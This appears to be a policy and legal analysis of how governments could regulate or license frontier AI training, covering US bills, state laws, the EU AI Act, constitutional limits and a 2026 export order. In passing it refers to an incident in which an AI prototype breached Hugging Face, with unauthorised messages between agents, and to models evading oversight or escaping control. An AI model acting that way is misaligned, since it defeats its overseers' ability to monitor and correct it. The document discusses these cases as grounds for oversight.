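The United States had a notice rule for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports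 every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order applied to training itself, so it covered even a company that never meant to sell its model. Its closest precedent is the rule for the lowest risk class in the EU's contained-use directive, which also requires only notice. But the directive stays in force until legislators change it, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order on his first day. Trump's order of June 2026 only created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

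The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before the training run begins. The Commission can fine a company that fails to notify it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

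The same Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which seems to contradict the duty to notify. The duty probably falls only on a "provider", a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Suppose a company decides on 1 February to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It should notify the Commission by 15 February if it plans to sell the model in Europe, but apparently need not notify anyone if it wants the model only for experiments.

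The Act's preamble suggests that a company has marketed a model if it uses the model internally for something essential to a product, or in a way that affects people's rights. The duty would probably not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI never intended to release it. Like the FDA, the Commission has most power over companies that want to sell something. It can make a company withdraw a model from the market, but it has no comparable power over training.

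### State laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

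Under California's law, an AI company chooses its own tests and decides what level of risk is acceptable. The state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its published plan, but cannot order it to stop using a model. Animal laboratories also report on their own work, but federal inspectors visit them, whereas California has no inspectors for AI companies.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to register with the state. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups all three as closely related laws that the bill would override.

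Such laws can be hard to pass. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill with the same compute threshold as California's cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The proposal for a development licence

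In the influential paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for stronger powers. Because penalties apply only after a company has broken the rules, they argued that governments could instead require a licence to deploy the most capable models widely, and potentially to develop them. They cited aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that already need permission. They also warned that such rules might be excessive for the models of 2023, and proposed safety standards and reporting requirements alongside licensing.

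A development licence would be the nearest equivalent in AI to the NRC's construction permit. But an official would learn much less about the dangers from a training plan than from a reactor's design.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, criticized the proposal in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that an AI model is a general-purpose tool whose developer cannot foresee every use, so the law should regulate applications. He feared that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and shut out independent researchers who might find a model's faults. This is a serious objection, especially if large developers help write the licensing conditions. But a rule on uses would protect outsiders from an accident during development only if it counted a company's own tests as a use.

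Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using training compute as the trigger for regulation and would regulate the developer instead. Their approach could still include licences, just as a bank needs a charter before it opens. But the licence would cover the company, which could then start new training runs without seeking approval for each one, much as Dow can run new experiments in its licensed reactor.

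### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a compute trigger with tests of company size. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and increases their duties in two steps:

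| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit, report on internal use every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification body |

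The spending tests follow the developer-based approach, but the compute test excludes a company that spends billions on smaller models. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's name, offices, main owners and a contact, and does not describe any training run. The requirement does not work as a licence, because the bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed statement. It is closer to the registration of a laboratory that uses rabbits than to that of a laboratory that handles anthrax.

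The verification bodies would have more influence. The Commerce Department would license them, and a very large developer would have to give them access to its records, staff and systems. The bodies would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The company would have two weeks to explain how it would respond to their recommendations.

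This is delegated review, with some of the weaknesses of commercial review boards. The company would choose its verifier, and few companies spend $10 billion on AI, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest to prevent leniency. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed proved unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the fault. Unlike an IRB, the verifier could not veto an experiment. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

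The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. The bill allows this only when there is an imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

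The first order would last up to 45 days and take effect as soon as the company received it. Until the secretary issued a final order, the company could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds, though it could ask the department for a quick hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by showing that the danger remained. The order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who deliberately violated the order could face ten years in prison.

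Like an FDA clinical hold, an emergency order would take effect before any appeal. But the FDA has already read the plan for the trial, while the secretary would not see training plans in advance. The bill is also ambiguous about when the power begins. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company might argue that its first run was not covered until it passed that threshold. The government could reply that the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training".

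In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours of connecting the attack to its test on 20 July. An emergency order could not have prevented the intrusion, because nobody in government knew about the test. A verifier might have done more if it had spoken to the team that noticed unauthorised messages between agents in May. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act a "visibility bill at heart", which fits this example.

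### Other ways to stop work

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The pause resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, except that scientists joined that one voluntarily.

After the pause, regulation could resemble reactor licensing. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It is less clear whether a company would need a permit for each training run. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes" for both development and deployment, and monitoring at every stage.

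According to the sponsors' summary, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes a system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to break into secure systems without authorisation. If one such ability were enough, the ban might cover models that already exist, including OpenAI's prototype.

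People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme, but anyone who makes an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has offered Congress a much narrower draft. CNA, citing Politico, reported in October 2026 that the draft would let the government act only against an imminent risk about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Maryland's attorney general similarly has to ask a court to stop unlawful research on human subjects. A judge would protect companies from a hasty or politically motivated order, but the model could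 keep running during the court case.

The Senate draft concentrates on release, and its reported terms do not include a power to stop training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block an unsafe release, though the decision could be challenged in court. The FDA can similarly keep a drug off the market, but a drug company must show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it.

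The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, much as the select agent programme can suspend a laboratory after a serious breach. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Either limit would have kept the bill from applying to the Hugging Face breach, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

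| Proposal | Who could stop work | What they could stop | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Development, internal use and release | In House committees, with a rewrite under way |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new department | Advanced development and deployment | Introduced in both houses |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Release and use | Shown to lawmakers in October |
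| Senate draft | Federal government | Release | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Systems offered to others | In a House committee |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the prospects for regulation but does not guarantee it. They will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto by President Trump takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need substantial Republican support to enact anything he vetoed. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

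The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would let states keep stricter laws. It would also require audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement, which would bring the law closer to regulating research. She had published only a summary of her version by late November.

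### Pledges to admit outside evaluators

Companies have offered some oversight voluntarily. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both men and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

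Embedded evaluators could see dangerous work as it happens, like the NRC inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. But those inspectors work for a government agency that can shut the plant down. The pledges do not give evaluators a legal right to enter, see particular records or stop an experiment, and do not bind other companies.

A company can also decide for itself what its promise requires. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause work if their safeguards fell behind. No regulator was responsible for deciding whether the safeguards had fallen behind.

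## What legal limits would a training licence face?

Congress could probably require a licence for large training runs in the United States, if the law dealt with safety rather than ideas and let companies challenge a refusal in court. No court has ruled on such a law, so lawyers have to reason from cases about encryption, junkyards and driving licences. Without a new law the government can do much less, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to force two AI models offline within hours.

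### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment protects the papers that a company's researchers publish and probably much of the code they write. It is less clear whether the amendment protects a training run, in which chips adjust billions of numbers that no person reads.

The closest cases concern encryption software. In 1999 an appeals court rejected export licensing in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish a program called Snuffle. The court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not extend the same protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. It later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled on it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code but held that judges must also consider what the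 code can do.

Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them. Weights are more like object code, because they only instruct a machine. On this view, a training run is mostly conduct.

A company could reasonably reply that a training licence might burden speech, because a language model produces text for people to read. It could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although ink itself is not speech, and a 2011 case in which the Court wrote that creating information counts as speech. Judges may not have to settle this. Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts disagreed about whether software is speech but upheld the rule anyway, because the government had a good enough reason to regulate what the software did.

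How good the reason must be depends on what the licence requires:

| Condition of the licence | Likely test | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the training computers from the internet | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim, and a rule substantially related to it |
| Prevent the model from explaining how to make a pathogen | Possibly strict scrutiny, because the rule depends on content | A compelling aim, and a narrowly tailored rule |
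| Keep the training method secret | The test for prior restraints, which are bans on publication | That publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important aims, so Mark and Scher expect AI safety to qualify. Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy. But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an American group from teaching terrorist organisations peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring the government to prove that those organisations planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help more with biological weapons than with loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

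A secrecy rule would be the hardest to defend. The government persuaded a judge to stop publication in the *Progressive* case, but that article was about the hydrogen bomb. The modest damage from the Hugging Face breach would hardly justify banning papers on how to train an agent.

A licence that restricts protected speech also needs procedural safeguards. Officials must have clear criteria, decide promptly and justify a refusal, and the applicant must be able to go to court. Clear criteria would be easier to write if the licence covered only containment and security.

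### May inspectors enter without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 Bill Barlow, who ran an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector into his working area without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with him in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it made the warrant easy to get. An inspector can get one by showing that a neutral inspection plan selected the firm, even without evidence that the firm has broken a rule.

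The Supreme Court allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it applied this exception to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had asked for the owner's licence and records and then found stolen vehicles. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary. The law must also limit inspectors' discretion as a warrant would, for example by specifying when they may inspect and what they may examine.

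*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) took a narrow view of the exception. The city required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand. The Court struck down this requirement because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It added that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard.

AI training is not on that list and has little history of regulation. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court rejected the idea that a dangerous new industry must first have a long history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example. If Congress passed a detailed licensing law for AI, a court could treat the industry the same way.

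Nuclear and pathogen laboratories rarely have this argument, because they agree to inspection in order to get permission to hold the material. NRC rules require licensees to open their premises and records to inspectors, and the select agent rules allow inspections without notice. A laboratory that refuses can lose its licence or registration. There are limits on which rights the government can make licensees give up, but inspection is clearly connected to the danger of keeping uranium or anthrax.

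Congress could attach the same condition to a training licence. A cautious law would also let the regulator seek a warrant if a company turned inspectors away. These warrants would be easy to get because the standard in *Barlow's* is so low. Warrants would matter more when searching for secret training runs, because a company that never applied for a licence has not agreed to any inspection, and no inspection plan will include a data centre that the regulator does not know about.

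### Must Congress speak clearly?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Two years later, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a question of that importance, and they find no agency with the necessary authority.

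Congress could leave the technical details to an agency if it gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this fairly lenient test again in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. It also accepted that a private body may help an agency that keeps the final decision, which makes bills that rely on private verifiers easier to defend.

Slow procedure may be a bigger problem than delegation. If an agency wants to lower the compute threshold for a licence, White House review of the proposal can take 90 days, public comment 60 and review of the final rule another 90. Those 240 days are about as long as better algorithms take to halve the computation needed for a given level of performance. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. But an agency with little expertise can learn of its mistakes through public comment, so Congress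 could limit the exemption to changes in the threshold.

### What process is due when officials refuse a licence?

A company that has never held a licence has a weak claim to a hearing under the Constitution, because hoping for permission does not create a right to it. A company that already has a licence has a stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971) the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire, so that companies do not acquire an indefinite right to them. They also want the law to specify when any right begins, since a developer may spend heavily before training starts.

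In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing, as when they seize diseased food. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) suggests how judges may test a claim of urgency in AI. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Officials said the company might disable or alter its models during military operations, but Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had deployed them.

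The court held that, because the government had shown no urgency, it should have disclosed its unclassified reasons and let Anthropic reply before acting. The ruling comes from a trial court and concerns a company's reputation and eligibility for contracts, not a licence. But an official reviewing a training plan could easily make a similar technical mistake, and letting the company reply would often correct it. If the regulator also wanted to impose fines, *Jarkesy* raises doubts about whether it could do so through in-house hearings.

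### What could the government do without a new law?

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, surveyed the government's current powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force. It concludes that they cannot support a full licensing system, but it finds five of them promising for parts of one:

| Power | Possible use | Main weakness |
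|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training | Presidents have used it mostly to secure supplies |
| Export Administration Regulations | License transfers of technology to foreigners | Generally exempt published software |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreign customers | Needs a declared emergency of largely foreign origin |
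| Funding and contract conditions | Impose safety rules on recipients | Companies can refuse the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Punish unfair or deceptive practices | Awkward for dangers such as weapons development |

The Defense Production Act is the most disputed source of authority. The memo calls the public arguments against Biden's reporting rule legally dubious. Mark and Scher accept that the Act might let the government demand information, but doubt that it would let the government restrict a model's release. So the government could probably use the Act to learn about a training run, but not to stop it.

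The Atomic Energy Act ranks lower, although it is the clearest American precedent for controlling private research. An advanced model might work out Restricted Data from public sources, so the Department of Energy could in theory require a permit for any model likely to do so. But the department might struggle to prove that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used against the United States. A court might also treat the permit requirement as a prior restraint on speech.

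The memo ranks the Select Agent Program last. The 2002 law requires the health department to keep listed pathogens away from terrorists, and that duty could be stretched to cover AI models that help people make such pathogens. But the department reads its power more narrowly and has little expertise in AI, and the memo predicts that courts would reject the broader reading. An ordinary training run wouldn't trigger either law, because it involves no pathogens and usually no nuclear secrets.

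### The export order against Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic could not identify foreign users quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

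The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one unprecedented in breadth. Press reports traced the letter to a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way round the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

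The legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that users see a model's answers but never its weights or code. The department could have replied that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers. One of the two rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, so it gives little support to a ban on all foreigners.

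On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* No court ruled on the order. A customer with employees in Canada had sued but dropped the case once the models were back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

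The department had shown that it could take a model out of use in an evening, with no new statute, public comment or hearing. But it could not do so precisely, and a rule about foreigners cut off American customers too. The order also left Anthropic free to train new models. The part that came closest to regulating research was the ban on foreign employees, since many AI researchers are not American. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, other companies might need licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. That would regulate research, but based on the researchers' nationality rather than the danger of their experiments.

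### What federal contracts might add

The government has more influence over large AI developers through contracts than through grants, because these developers rely mainly on private capital. The president can set terms for government purchases if the terms are reasonably connected to economy and efficiency. According to the Institute for Law and AI's memo, safety terms in AI contracts would probably pass this test. Such terms could require a supplier to follow set practices whenever it trains a large model.

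Anthropic's dispute with the military shows that this pressure is much stronger when it also binds the government's suppliers, because they are AI companies' customers too. By refusing to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the company risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. But it estimated that the wider ban, which also covered its dealings with military contractors, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

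The memo suggests using this force to forbid contractors from dealing with AI companies that ignore safety conditions, and says courts would probably allow it. The August ruling makes that less certain, because the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the defence secretary had no authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. A published safety rule that applied to every developer would be easier to defend than an order aimed at one critic of the government. Still, contract terms reflect what the buyer wants, and in this dispute the government wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

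### Freedom of research in the European Union

Article 52 of the EU Charter allows limits on scientific research, even though the Charter says research shall be free of constraint. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the freedom intact and be a proportionate way to serve a public aim or protect other people's rights. A European court would therefore mainly ask whether a less restrictive rule would be enough. The contained-use directive offers a model, because it requires consent only for the more dangerous work.

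Germany's constitution protects research without listing any exceptions. Even so, in 2010 the country's Constitutional Court upheld disputed parts of the Genetic Engineering Act and accepted that parliament could act before scientists had settled how dangerous the technology was.

Every EU law also needs a legal basis in the EU's treaties. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise the internal market, which suits models that companies intend to sell. The contained-use directive rests on the power to protect the environment, which extends to human health. A licence to train a model that nobody plans to sell would be hard to justify under the internal market power, so the EU might have to rely on another power or leave the licence to national parliaments.
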